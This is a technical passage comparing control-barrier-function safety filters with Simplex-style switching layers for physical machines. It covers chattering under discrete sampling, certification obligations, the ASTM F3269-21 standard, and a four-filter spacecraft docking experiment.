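The trouble can also start on its own during the vehicle's final approach, when its speed is close to γ times the remaining distance. If the speed is wrong by a small amount e, the cap changes by about −e/x₂, and holding that command for 0.1 seconds changes the speed by −0.1e/x₂. At a speed of 0.1 metres per second, this cancels the error. At 0.05, it leaves an equal error in the opposite direction. Below 0.05, every correction makes the error larger, and the effect gets stronger as the vehicle slows.

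This happens in a step-by-step calculation to six decimal places, starting from rest at 1.75 metres with γ = 1. The commands are smooth for almost five seconds. The command is −0.02 at 4.8 seconds, −0.15 at 5.1, 1 at 5.2 and −0.97 at 5.3. Just before six seconds, the vehicle goes more than a millimetre past the wall. More precise arithmetic delays the first large swing but does not prevent it, because any error, however small, eventually grows.

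Brunke and colleagues derive a sampling time short enough to guarantee safety, but their formula divides by a bound on how steeply the filter's output changes with the state. The vehicle's filter has no such bound because its slope, about 1/x₂, grows without limit as the vehicle slows, so the theorem doesn't apply at any sampling time.

### Testing the next state

A designer can instead use the discrete-step condition, h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now). Holding a command u for 0.1 seconds lowers the vehicle's h by (1 + u)(0.2x₂ + 0.01u), so the condition becomes

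(1 + u)(20x₂ + u) ≤ 100γh.

The command still appears in the condition when x₂ = 0, so the filter now stays active when the vehicle is at rest. When the vehicle is at rest 1 millimetre from the wall, h is 0.002. With γ = 1, the condition is u² + u ≤ 0.2, and the largest permitted command is 0.17.

This command reduces h to zero, and the vehicle moves at 0.017 metres per second. The condition is now (1 + u)(0.34 + u) ≤ 0, so the nearest permitted command is −0.34, which exactly reverses the vehicle's velocity. The next condition is (1 + u)(u − 0.34) ≤ 0, which permits 0.34, and this command reverses the velocity again. The command alternates between 0.34 and −0.34 forever.

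The size of the swing depends on the vehicle's remaining speed when it last reaches the edge of the safe set. If the vehicle starts 1.75 metres away, the filter brakes once at −0.53 and then twelve times at −1. This leaves a speed of 0.047 metres per second, and the command alternates between 0.94 and −0.94. The swing is almost as large as the switching filter's, and the command reverses ten times a second instead of five.

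| γ | Swing, starting at rest 1 mm from the wall | Swing, arriving from 1.75 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.34 | ±0.94 |
| 0.5 | ±0.09 | ±0.68 |
| 0.1 | ±0.01 | dies out |

A smaller γ therefore reduces the swing, but whether the swing disappears depends on how the vehicle gets there. Forward motion damps the alternation, because each step with a small command multiplies the alternating part by roughly (20x₂ − 1)/(20x₂ + 1), whose magnitude is less than 1. With γ = 0.1, the vehicle covers the last metre slowly enough for this damping to remove the alternation. With γ = 0.5, it still brakes almost fully until the end, leaving hardly any distance for damping. From a standing start at 1 millimetre, the distance is too short at any γ.

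These figures use h = −2x₁ − x₂² whether the vehicle moves forwards or backwards. Hobbs and colleagues define h as −x₁ when the vehicle stands still or backs away. With that definition and γ = 1, the commands after the first one are −0.31, 0.27, −0.24 and 0.21, and the swings keep shrinking, but more and more slowly. So the definition of h for a vehicle that isn't moving forwards can determine whether the filter chatters indefinitely, even though it doesn't affect which states are safe.

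The discrete condition also applies only at the instants when the filter acts. In the ±0.34 cycle, the vehicle goes about 0.3 millimetres past the wall between two of those instants. A buffer of a third of a millimetre would prevent this and barely affect this vehicle's performance. For machines with more complicated dynamics, the main drawback of a discrete condition is the computation it requires. The command affects h through the model's next state, so the problem is usually no longer a quadratic program and may be too slow to solve at every step.

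### Barriers that the command always affects

Another approach keeps the continuous-time condition but removes the states at which the command loses its influence. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues demonstrate the problem with these states in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, using a model with two state variables identified from quadrotor flight data. The safe set is an ellipse, the primary controller always sends −0.1, and the filter acts a thousand times a second. The filter's commands ranged from −3.20 to 2.04, up to 32 times the size of the primary controller's command, and the state left the safe set.

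They propose three remedies. The first adds a term to the objective that pulls the command towards a backup controller's command u_b wherever b, the command's influence on h, is small. For a single actuator, when the barrier condition does not bind, the result is

u_act = (b²·u_des + r·u_b)/(b² + r),

where r is a weight that the designer chooses. This is the blended filter from the switching designs, with a weight that depends on b instead of on the distance to danger. In the simulation it removed both the chatter and the violation.

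The drawback is that b can be small in states that are not dangerous. For example, b is zero whenever the vehicle stands still, even 1.75 metres from the wall. If the backup command is zero, the vehicle never starts moving. If the backup command is full braking and r = 1, the vehicle reverses away from the wall and settles at half a metre per second, even though the primary controller requests full throttle throughout. Brunke and colleagues warn of this problem and require a backup controller that takes the system out of such states.

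The second remedy moves or rotates the safe set so that the states with b = 0 fall where the primary controller is safe on its own. Rotating the ellipse by 30 degrees worked in the simulation. However, the designer must then prove that the rotated function is still a valid barrier function. The designer must also know where the primary controller is safe, which is unknown for a learned controller.

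The third replaces the ellipse with several straight limits, functions of the form h = p·x + c, where p and c are constants. If the commands push in fixed directions, b is then the same at every state. The rule that the vehicle's speed may be at most 0.75 times its distance to the wall is a limit of this kind, with b = −1 everywhere. With γ = 1 its cap is

u ≤ 0.75·(distance) − 1.75x₂.

When the vehicle is at rest 1 millimetre from the wall, the cap is 0.00075. An error in the speed never changes the command by more than 1.75 times the error, so with ten commands a second the vehicle approaches the wall smoothly and never passes it. But it takes about 8.6 seconds to come within a centimetre of the wall, compared with 5.5 under the continuous filter based on the braking formula, and it reaches at most 0.55 metres per second instead of 0.83.

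Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2025) develop this idea using several curved barriers. Each barrier may lose its influence at some states, but they never all lose it at the same state. Their simulated system has the same equations of motion as the vehicle. The original safe set is the ellipse x₁² + 2x₂² ≤ 1, the desired command is always −1, and the actuator limit is ±2.

The leftmost point of this ellipse resembles standing still at the wall, and the barrier condition permits every command there. An outward command of 1, held for one step, lowers h by about three times the square of the step length. This is 0.03 at ten commands a second and 3 × 10⁻⁸ at 10,000. A faster filter therefore almost eliminates the violation at each step, but the command can still jump. Brunke and colleagues observed chatter and violations with the single barrier even at 10,000 commands a second.

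The two barriers are larger ellipses, one centred well above the original and one well below. The new safe set is the lens where they overlap. At its left tip, the upper ellipse sets a minimum command and the lower one sets a maximum. The published numbers imply that only commands within about 0.02 of zero remain, and the machine needs such commands to stay near the tip. In the simulation, this filter did not chatter and the machine stayed in the safe set.

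By the same numbers, the lens covers about 81 per cent of the original ellipse. A designer also has to find the barriers, which Brunke and colleagues do by sampling candidates and testing them on many states. The designer must then show that some command always satisfies all the barriers together, which they call challenging for general nonlinear systems. The formal guarantee held at 10,000 commands a second, with the safe set tightened slightly. At 100 a second, the tightening the theorem requires left the program without a solution. Without tightening, the filter behaved much as before but had no formal guarantee.

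They also flew a real quadrotor with limits on height and vertical speed, and the filter acted 60 times a second. With one barrier, the commands oscillated and the quadrotor left the safe set, but with two it stayed inside. This is good evidence that the remedy works outside the conditions of its proof, though they tested only one machine and one reference path.

### Penalising future corrections

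Predictive filters can chatter too. The standard version counts only the correction to the next command, so it lets the machine come very close to a limit and then corrects hard. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, change the objective to a weighted sum of the corrections over the next M steps:

minimise Σ w(j)·‖u_des(j) − u(j)‖², for j = 0 to M − 1.

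With M = 1 this is the standard filter. For larger M, the filter needs the primary controller's future commands, which it estimates by running the controller on the model for M steps without the filter.

In a test on a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0, a controller pushed the quadrotor towards a limit. With M = 1, it swung back and forth near the limit by an average of 16.3 centimetres from peak to peak, compared with 3.6 centimetres with M = 10.

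The new objective leaves the constraints unchanged, so the safety proof still holds, but that proof does not cover chatter. Minimising the sum does not always produce a steady command. Suppose the vehicle is stationary at the wall, the desired command is always 1, and M = 2 with equal weights. Staying still gives a sum of 1² + 1² = 2. Backing away at −0.19 and then accelerating at 0.48 gives 1.19² + 0.52² ≈ 1.7, so the filter plans to reverse first. Whether the vehicle settles after that depends on later plans, so the evidence that longer horizons reduce chatter is experimental.

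The method also needs a primary controller that the filter can query about states the machine has not reached, so it would not work with a human pilot. The designer has to tune M and the weights, and a larger M makes the filter intervene earlier. The filter's forecast also assumes that the primary controller runs alone, so it becomes less accurate when the filter changes the commands.

A designer could penalise changes in the command directly, as an earlier predictive filter for miniature race cars did. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues object that this also alters safe commands that change rapidly. A fixed limit on how fast the command may change leaves smaller oscillations untouched if it is too loose, and restricts the primary controller everywhere if it is too tight.

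### Smoothing the formula and filtering the noise

The barrier filter's closed formula has a kink at ψ = 0, where the desired command only just satisfies the condition and the filter starts to act. A smooth formula replaces the −ψ in the correction with a rounded quantity that is never smaller than −ψ or zero, such as

½(−ψ + √(ψ² + σ‖b‖⁴)),

where σ sets how much it rounds. The barrier condition still holds, and no solver is needed.

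Rounding makes the filter intervene more. One metre from the wall at speed 1, with γ = 1, σ = 0.1 and full throttle requested, the filter commands −0.56 instead of −0.5. On the edge of the safe set at the same speed, the formula gives −1.05, which is more than the brakes can deliver. Clipping this to −1 is safe for a vehicle with one actuator. Rounding also does not remove the jump at the wall. When h = 0, the formula still approaches full braking as the speed approaches zero, but at rest it passes full throttle.

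Sensor noise can cause chatter even where the output is continuous and the command has full influence. Malik (2026), in *The Space-Time Transform*, simulates a machine whose command sets its jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes, between −3.2 and 3.2 metres per second cubed. The machine starts 9.3 metres from a boundary and approaches it at 6 metres per second. The filter acts 200 times a second, using measurements with typical errors of 0.1 metres in position and 0.3 metres per second in speed.

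The barrier condition multiplies the speed by 6.71 and the position by 3.315, so noise alone moves the required command by about 2 metres per second cubed, almost two thirds of the limit. With a buffer of 5 centimetres, the standard filter kept the machine safe in all 50 runs. But the total variation of its commands, the sum of the sizes of all changes during a run, averaged 2,178. Each run has 1,300 commands, so the average change from one to the next was about 1.7 metres per second cubed.

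An engineer could smooth the command after the filter, but then the machine receives a command the filter has not checked. In the wall example, braking one control period late was enough to cause a collision. Smoothing the measured h before the filter also adds a delay, so the machine can cross the boundary while the smoothed value is still positive.

Malik instead averages only the part of the barrier condition that does not depend on the command, giving recent values the most weight. The command can therefore still respond immediately. With the same buffer, this filter was also safe in all 50 runs, and its total variation was 20.9.

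With averaging, the exact guarantee no longer holds. The average lags behind the true value by at most about L/p, where L bounds how fast the true value changes and p is the speed of the averaging. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the machine stays within a slightly larger set, which extends past the boundary by an amount that grows with L/p. Slower averaging removes more noise but enlarges this set. The claim elsewhere in the paper of exact safety for the physical boundary contradicts the theorem.

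The type of averaging also matters. A second version, built on a Bessel filter, which delays all slow signals by nearly the same time, was safe in only 92 per cent of the runs. Fifty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. Malik also tested a filter that smoothed h beforehand, and it failed in every run. But the smoothing removed the command from the safety condition altogether, so the comparison does not show how a well-designed state estimator placed before a standard barrier filter would have performed.

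## Which design is easier to certify

Certifying a safety layer takes three steps. The first is to prove that the method keeps a mathematical model of the machine safe. Engineers then have to verify that the software does what the proof assumes, on the computer that will run it. Finally, an authority decides whether the evidence meets its criteria for that class of machine. A layer can pass one step and fail another, so the design with the shorter proof is not always easier to certify.

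### From the proof to the program

When the vehicle is stopped at the wall, the barrier condition permits every command, but computing the barrier filter's cap, γh/(2x₂) − 1, requires dividing zero by zero. In standard floating-point arithmetic the result is "not a number", and every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false.

Suppose the cap is "not a number" (NaN) and the desired command is full throttle. Any check of whether one is larger than the other comes out false. A program that sends the cap only if the desired command is larger therefore passes full throttle to the actuators, while a program that sends the desired command only if it is at most the cap passes NaN. Both programs implement the same formula, and the proof doesn't distinguish between them.

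The runtime assurance layer is itself safety-critical, so Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" A second layer to watch it would raise the same question. They report that supporters of Simplex answer with simple switching logic and backup manoeuvres planned in advance, while other designs may rely more on mathematical proof. Automated tools can help with either approach, by proving theorems about an algorithm or by searching all the states of its decision logic for errors. But these tools need precise requirements to check against, and Hobbs and colleagues quote the view that writing them is arguably the biggest bottleneck.

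Engineers can divide the work by giving each component a contract, which states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. For the vehicle, suppose the estimation software guarantees that the predicted position is right to within a centimetre and the predicted speed to within 0.05 metres per second. The brakes guarantee to respond within 10 milliseconds. At 1.3 metres per second, the estimation errors can make the true h lower than the predicted one by

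2(0.01) + 2(1.3)(0.05) + 0.05² ≈ 0.15,

and 10 milliseconds of extra throttle can take off another 0.05. The switching test must therefore demand a predicted h of at least 0.21 instead of 0. In the run at ten commands a second, the filter would then reject the state with h = 0.12 and start braking at 1.2 seconds instead of 1.3. If the engineer later fits different brakes, only their contract and this margin need another check.

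Contracts of this kind serve both designs. The designs differ in what the layer itself has to guarantee.

### What a switch has to show

The proof for the region-based Simplex filter took two lines, but each of its assumptions needs evidence of its own:

- An invariant set. From every state in the set S, the backup controller must keep the machine in S for ever, with each command held for a full control period.
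- A verified backup controller. The software that actually runs must behave as the invariance proof assumes, within the actuator limits.
- A sound test. Whenever the test accepts a command, the next state must lie in S, despite errors in the measurements, the model and the arithmetic. If the test rejects a safe command, only performance suffers.
- A bounded delay. The test must finish, and the backup command must reach the actuators, within the time that the proof allows.
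- A safe return. When the layer hands control back, the machine must be in a state from which the layer can still intervene in time.

Many papers omit the invariant set. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that the original work on Simplex, and much recent work, assumes a verified backup controller and a correct switching rule. In their view, a design without this verification loses every guarantee Simplex was meant to provide.

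The verification is difficult because it must cover unlimited time. Reachability tools can stop only when a newly computed set of states lies wholly inside the earlier ones. Under permanent full braking, the vehicle eventually reverses faster and faster, so each new set contains speeds that no earlier set had. The tool never finishes, although the formula for h immediately shows that the vehicle is safe.

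Once a backup controller has braked the vehicle and is holding it at rest, the state no longer changes, so the tool can stop. But if accumulated errors widen the computed set by even a millimetre per period, each new set extends beyond the earlier ones, and the check fails for this controller too.

The delay matters because d extra seconds of throttle lower h by 4x₂d + 2d². In the run at ten commands a second, h was 0.12 and the speed was 1.3 when the filter first braked, so the brakes could have responded up to 23 milliseconds late without a collision. That margin happened to result from the starting position. The test guarantees only that h is not negative, so without a buffer the proof allows no delay.

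### What a minimally invasive filter has to show

For a barrier filter, the corresponding list is:

- A valid barrier function. Any command that satisfies the barrier condition must keep the machine in a set S that lies within the constraint set.
- A permitted command in every state. At each state in S, the actuators must be able to deliver at least one command that satisfies all the conditions together.
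- A correct solver with a bounded running time. The program must find a permitted command whenever one exists, and must do so before the control period ends.
- Safety between samples. Holding the command for a full period must also be safe, which the continuous-time condition does not guarantee. The vehicle's barrier filter crossed the wall for this reason.
- A plan for solver failure. The layer must have something safe to send when the solver returns no answer, a wrong answer or a late one.

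The first four items do not include a backup controller, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the explicit barrier filter is the only one of their four basic algorithms that does not need one. In practice, though, the easiest way to prove that a permitted command exists is to name one. For the vehicle, that command is full braking, which keeps h constant. Full braking is then a backup controller used only in the proof, so nobody has to certify its software. If the engineer also uses it when the solver fails, it has to run on the machine and needs the same evidence as the backup controller in a switching design.

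Certifying a predictive filter involves checking a terminal set and terminal controller instead of a barrier function. If the solver fails, the system can follow the unused part of the last plan. But the planning problem is larger, so its running time is harder to bound.

### The case for switching

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger and colleagues (October 2026) compare the designs by the strength of their guarantees, their conservatism, their computing cost and the effort of certifying them. Apart from chattering, whose causes are narrower than the paper suggests, they hold the following against barrier filters:

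- If the command doesn't enter the equations of motion linearly, the filter has to solve a non-convex problem at each step, and its worst-case running time is difficult to bound.
- The filter considers only the present instant, so it can reach a state where no command satisfies all the constraints within the actuator limits.
- Nobody has a general method for constructing a valid barrier function for a nonlinear machine with limited actuators.

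They reject blending, and also reject reachability analysis at run time because it takes too much computing. A switch that uses a safe set computed beforehand avoids that computation.

Their own layer, for the delivery robot, follows this plan. The state consists of the robot's sideways distance from its path and its error in heading. The curvature of the path can vary, and a sharp bend makes recovery harder. The method has the following steps:

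1. The computer looks for an ellipse around zero error in which neighbouring trajectories under the backup controller always draw closer together, whatever the curvature. It proves this on small boxes that cover the ellipse, and splits any box where its bounds are too loose.
2. It divides the possible curvatures into narrow bands and the states into cells. For each cell and band, it computes a tube that is certain to contain every trajectory from that cell for 3.5 seconds. It accepts the cell if the tube stays within a metre of the path and at some moment lies wholly inside the ellipse. Otherwise it splits the cell and tries again, up to a fixed depth.
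3. While the robot drives, the layer estimates the range of curvatures ahead and predicts where the learned controller's command would lead. It passes the command if the predicted state lies in an accepted cell for every band in that range.

The computation before driving took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each of the 24 versions of the backup controller that Jäger and colleagues tried. The computation while driving is little more than a look-up. In 81,749 decisions on the real robot, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, about 8 per cent of the 50-millisecond control period.

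These figures make it plausible that the layer always finishes in time, but they do not bound its running time. The slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average one, and Jäger and colleagues leave the explanation and a formal timing analysis to future work. The sample contains 81,749 decisions without an overrun, covering about 68 minutes of driving. If the decisions were independent, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that overruns happen less often than once in 27,000 decisions. At 20 decisions a second, that still allows up to 2.6 overruns an hour. An aviation authority working to a limit of one failure in a billion hours would need an analysis of the code and the processor.

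The robot's processor was also an Intel Core i7, which is much more powerful than the computers in many small machines. Jäger and colleagues found that their switch ran fast on it, but they did not time a barrier filter, so their measurements are not evidence that a filter would be slow.

### What the robot's proof still lacks

The published work does not fully meet several of the switch's obligations. The soundness of the test depends on the estimate of curvature, which the layer makes by fitting a circle through nearby points of the path. A narrow window of points makes the estimate sensitive to noise and causes needless interventions, while a wide one can underestimate a sharp bend and let the layer accept a state from which the backup controller cannot recover. Jäger and colleagues call this trade-off safety-critical and used the wide window on the real robot.

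There is a smaller gap in how control returns to the learned controller. In the published pseudocode, when the robot is back in the ellipse, the layer sends the learned controller's command in the same period without testing it. At its top speed and turning rate, the robot can move 7.5 centimetres and turn by 19 degrees before the next test. The untested command is probably harmless because the ellipse is well inside the accepted region, but a complete proof would have to show this for every state in the ellipse.

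The look-ahead of fifteen periods, which the real robot needed, also weakens the argument. With a look-ahead of one period, the backup controller takes over in the state that the layer accepted one period earlier, but with fifteen, the layer has accepted a later state and has not tested the one where the takeover happens. A simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise had indicated that ten periods would be enough, but the real robot broke its limit at ten.

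In their last test, Jäger and colleagues applied the layer to a neural network that they had trained to copy a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, with a look-ahead of twelve periods, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Excluding the start and end of the track, the layer intervened about once per run, and never for much longer than a second. The network rarely needed correction, so these runs show that the layer doesn't hinder a competent controller. The earlier tests with injected faults are better evidence about safety.

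### Whether a filter needs a solver

The objection about non-convex problems does not apply to the delivery robot, because its speed and turning rate enter the equations of motion linearly. In fact, a barrier filter for this model needs no solver at all. If e is the distance from the path in metres, the function h = 1 − e² is non-negative exactly when the robot is within its limit. The robot may stop at any time, and stopping keeps h constant, so every state has a permitted command. When the robot heads away from the path at an angle θ, the barrier condition limits its speed to

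v ≤ γ(1 − e²)/(2e·sin θ).

At 0.8 metres from the path, heading outwards at 30 degrees, the limit is 0.45 metres per second for γ = 1.

This filter would be easier to certify than the switch, at least on paper, but would work less well. The turning rate has no direct effect on how fast h changes, so the filter never corrects the steering. If a fault kept steering the robot outwards, the robot would creep towards the edge of the permitted strip and almost stop there, whereas the switch would steer it back to its path. The filter would also need a margin for wheel slip and motor delay, as the switch did.

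A machine with several actuators often doesn't need a general solver either. If there is one barrier condition and each actuator has its own limits, the program can start from the desired command and move it in the direction b, which raises h fastest, until the barrier condition holds. Any actuator that reaches its limit along the way stops there. Each actuator reaches its limit at most once, so with m actuators the program needs at most m + 1 short calculations. In the earlier example with two actuators, the first was already at its limit of 1, so the program would raise the second from −1 to 0.5, which is the correct answer.

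Filters with many conditions, such as those along a simulated backup manoeuvre, usually need a numerical solver. Safety depends only on whether the solver's command is permitted, because failing to find the nearest permitted command affects only performance. A small verified program can therefore check that the command is permitted before sending it.

Suppose the vehicle is one metre from the wall at speed 1, with γ = 1 and full throttle requested. The correct answer is −0.5. If the solver returns −0.4, the left side of the barrier condition is −2(0.6) + 1 = −0.2, so the checking program rejects the command. If it returns −0.7, the left side is −2(0.3) + 1 = 0.4, so the program accepts the command, which is safe but brakes harder than necessary. If the answer is late or fails the test, the layer brakes fully.

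An engineer who tests each of the solver's answers before using it does not have to prove the solver correct, just as Mehmood and colleagues did not have to prove their backup controller correct. The engineer can also limit the solver's running time by stopping it after a fixed number of steps, because the test rejects any answer that is not good enough. The test also works for non-convex problems, although the solver may fail more often on them and the machine may brake more often.

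However, the layer now contains a switch, so it needs a verified backup command, a sound test and a bounded delay in addition to the barrier function. The engineer also has to show that the commands are smooth, because the test would accept a solver that alternated between −0.5 and −1. A filter protected in this way therefore rarely needs less evidence than a plain switch, although the solver is a weaker objection to the filter than it first appears.

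### Whether a barrier function is harder to find

Both designs need an invariant set, and a set built for one often works for the other. Inside the delivery robot's ellipse, for example, the backup controller's commands always reduce the energy-like quantity that defines the ellipse. The limit minus that quantity can therefore serve as a barrier function, and the backup command is always permitted.

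The larger region of accepted cells is harder to use with a barrier filter. Its edge has corners, so it has no smooth function h. The proof also shows only that the backup controller brings the robot from an accepted cell to the ellipse, and the robot may pass through unaccepted cells on the way. This is not a problem for a switch that keeps the backup controller in charge until the robot reaches the ellipse. But a barrier filter recomputes the command at every instant, and it would have no condition to apply in an unaccepted cell.

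The switch can use almost any set of starting states from which a fixed controller has been proved to recover, however irregular the set's shape. This is the strongest technical reason to call the switch easier to certify.

### Familiar manoeuvres and many modes

Hobbs and colleagues add that operators trust a manoeuvre that they understand and that matches their training. The F-16's ground collision system always uses the same roll and pull-up, which matches what pilots learn, and this is partly why they accepted it. Engineers can also verify each of a small set of fixed recoveries beforehand, and these take little computing, which helps on older aircraft. A barrier filter has no single manoeuvre to learn, since the size of its correction depends on the state, the request and γ. Operator trust matters less for a robot that nobody supervises.

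The requirements for the F-16 system, in order of precedence, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. The manoeuvre must not start during landing or aerial refuelling, at too low a speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The proof of an invariant set covers none of these conditions. A barrier filter would need the same exceptions, because even pulling away gently from a tanker is dangerous.

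A switching design has more modes when the machine has several backup manoeuvres. The corresponding system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine. If the layer can be in normal flight or any of the nine manoeuvres, there are ten modes and up to 90 changes from one to another, and the engineer has to rule out each change or show that it is safe. The delivery robot's violations with two backup controllers came from a change between modes.

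Handling two dangers at once is harder still. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular system that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area, the system avoids the ground and may cross the boundary. Separate modules are easier to verify, but more of the burden falls on the part that chooses between them. An integrated system can find a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs much more and takes much longer to develop.

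A barrier filter can remove the mode changes by putting both conditions into one optimization problem, which finds a command that satisfies both if one exists. The engineer still has to prove that such a command always exists. There may be none if only a full climb avoids the ground and only a turn stays inside the boundary.

### When the constraint holds and another state grows

A layer can keep every rule it was given while the machine runs out of control in some other respect. *When are safety filters safe?*, published in August 2025, studies when this happens under barrier filters. One of its examples has three state variables:

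- x₁ changes at the rate x₂;
- x₂ changes at the rate u, the command;
- x₃ changes at the rate 3x₁ + x₂ + a·x₃, where a is a constant.

The safety rule is x₁ ≥ 0. The command affects x₁ only through x₂, so the filter uses a high-order barrier function, which also keeps 2x₁ + x₂ non-negative. The original controller brings the system to rest for both a = −1 and a = 1.

With a = −1, the filtered system also settles. With a = 1, x₃ grows without limit. The reason is visible if one rewrites its rate of change as

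x₃ + x₁ + (2x₁ + x₂).

The filter keeps x₁ and the bracket non-negative, so x₃ grows at least as fast as e^t once it is positive. Starting from 0.01, x₃ exceeds 200 within ten seconds, and no command that satisfies the barrier condition can prevent this.

In this simulation the original controller would have kept x₁ non-negative without the filter. The filter intervened only because the barrier condition limits how quickly x₁ may fall, and its intervention caused a runaway in an otherwise safe run.

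The paper's test for this problem adapts an old idea from control theory, the minimum phase system, whose remaining states settle by themselves while a controller holds the measured output at zero. A barrier filter only has to keep h from becoming negative, so h can stay at any positive level. The new condition therefore requires that the remaining states can settle when the only signal influencing them is the slack in the barrier condition, which is never negative. For linear systems with one actuator, this is possible only if the remaining states settle on their own, which in the example means that a is negative.

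The theorem guarantees that some permitted commands keep all the states bounded, provided that the remaining states are stable enough and the barrier condition allows h to change quickly enough. The nearest permitted command may not be one of these, so a filter that sends it can meet the condition without being safe in this wider sense.

In a second example, a cart balances a pole that must stay within 60 degrees of upright. Under a plain filter, the pole stayed within its limit but the cart drifted away. A controller designed to also steady the cart failed with γ = 2 but succeeded with γ = 10. In a version with no drag on the cart and a motor at the pole's joint, adding a second condition to the program prevented the drift by making the cart's position and speed settle.

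The analysis assumes unlimited actuator strength, so a real machine could fail even where the theorem guarantees success. The paper lists actuator limits as future work.

A switching design can fail in the same way as a barrier filter. In the example with a = 1, the difference x₃ − x₁ changes at the rate (x₃ − x₁) + 4x₁. If x₃ is larger than x₁ and x₁ stays non-negative, the difference grows without limit whatever the command is. A switch whose backup controller protects only x₁ would therefore satisfy its own proof and still lose control of x₃. The vehicle's speed is similarly lost under permanent full braking.

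The remedy for both designs is to limit every state that matters in the constraint set, then prove that some bounded set is invariant. Switches built on an ellipse around a resting point, like the delivery robot's, do this from the start because the ellipse limits all the states together. A barrier function written for a single rule often doesn't, so the engineer has to add the analysis. This is another point in favour of switching for certification, though it comes from how people usually build the two designs.

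### What the aviation standard covers

The main published standard for such layers is a voluntary one from ASTM, a technical standards organisation. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), offers guidance to applicants who must give a civil aviation authority evidence that a layer keeps an unmanned aircraft acceptably safe. Under this edition, recovery commands should be deterministic and as simple as practicable. A fixed manoeuvre easily meets both criteria. A solver can also be deterministic, but its supporters would have to argue that nothing simpler is practicable.

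The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to showing at the design stage that a complex function is safe. It still uses the vocabulary of switching. The introduction describes a monitor that disengages the complex function and starts a recovery function, and the contents include a switch and a timing example.

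Hobbs and colleagues call Simplex a near-term certification path because the first edition of the standard based its criteria on that architecture, and they say the second edition leaves room for other filtering designs. An applicant with a barrier filter can therefore use the standard, but has to explain how a program that adjusts every command fits a document that describes a monitor, a switch and a recovery function. An applicant with a Simplex layer can describe it in the standard's terms.

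The scope of F3269-21, as the AI Standards Hub reproduces it, requires every component of the layer to meet the level of design assurance that a safety assessment sets. If the layer prevents a catastrophic failure, its software, including any solver it relies on, may have to meet the strictest requirements. The amount of trusted code therefore matters, which favours a look-up, a closed formula or a small program that checks a solver's answers. The scope excludes the integration of hardware and software, so the standard does not specify what evidence would show that a particular processor finishes in time.

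An industry standard is not regulatory approval. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who included employees of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, explained the thinking behind the second edition of the ASTM standard while it was still being revised. This shows that FAA staff took part in the discussion, but not that the FAA or its European counterpart, EASA, would accept a particular layer.

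Switching also has the stronger record of use. The F-16's ground collision system, a Simplex design that simulates its recovery manoeuvre, has flown on operational aircraft since 2014. Its military use does not show how a civil authority would judge such a design. The minimally invasive filters that Hobbs and colleagues list come from the research literature and include filters for lane keeping, walking robots, a Segway and a swarm of small laboratory robots. These examples show that the method works on real machines, but not that any authority has certified an optimisation-based filter.

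## Experiments that compare the two designs

The F-16's record shows that a switching filter can protect a real aircraft, but not whether a barrier filter would have done better. Answering that requires running both designs on the same task, as Dunlap and colleagues did in 2021 with a simulated spacecraft that docks with another. They built an explicit and an implicit version of each design and tested all four from the same starting state with the same unsafe primary controller.

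### Four filters on one docking task

A 12-kilogram spacecraft, the deputy, approaches a passive one, the chief, in orbit around the Earth. The deputy's thrusters push with up to 1 newton along each of three axes, which changes its speed along an axis by at most 0.083 metres per second every second. Its speed along each axis may not exceed 10 metres per second. Its total speed v also has to fall as the distance d to the chief shrinks:

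v ≤ 0.2 + 0.0041d,

in metres and seconds. The deputy starts 9.85 kilometres away. The primary controller is a standard linear feedback controller, not a learned one, and it flies at the chief without regard to either rule. Each filter acts once a second.

In this task the constraint set is itself a safe set, so there was no need to search for a smaller one. The published proof of this mistakenly compares the thrusters' force of 1 newton with a required acceleration of 0.286 metres per second squared, without dividing by the mass. The thrusters can deliver only 0.083 metres per second squared. The claim still holds, because the requirement assumes an approach at 41 metres per second, and speed along each axis is capped at 10. At 10 metres per second along one axis, the deputy has to decelerate at about 0.04 metres per second squared, and orbital effects add less than 0.01. A diagonal approach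 can be faster, but then thrusters on several axes can brake together.

The four filters worked as follows:

- The explicit switch predicted the state one second ahead. If that state broke a rule, it sent a command computed to hold the deputy exactly on the limit.
- The explicit barrier filter solved a quadratic program with one barrier condition for each rule.
- The implicit switch simulated five seconds of a backup controller that steers to a parking orbit, an ellipse around the chief on which the deputy needs no fuel. If the simulated path broke a rule, it sent the backup controller's command.
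- The implicit barrier filter imposed barrier conditions along the same kind of simulated path.

The primary controller broke the limits without a filter, and all four filters prevented this. The explicit switch let the deputy move along the limit, while the explicit barrier filter intervened earlier and kept the deputy off it. The implicit barrier filter's plots looked the same as the explicit one's, and only the implicit switch visibly chattered.

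This is weak evidence that an explicit switch avoids chattering, because the backup command was unusual. Suppose the deputy is 200 metres from the chief and moving at the speed limit, 1.02 metres per second. Ignoring orbital effects, it must slow by 0.0042 metres per second over the next second to stay at the limit, which takes a force of 0.05 newtons. A backup controller that fired full reverse thrust would slow it 20 times as much. The primary controller would then accelerate again, and chattering would begin as in the wall example.

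The explicit switch sent the 0.05 newtons instead. As long as the primary controller keeps commanding more speed, the test fails every second and the switch sends almost the same small command each time. Along a single axis, this is also the permitted command nearest to the primary controller's command, so what Dunlap and colleagues call a switch acts here almost like a minimally invasive filter that tests the next state.

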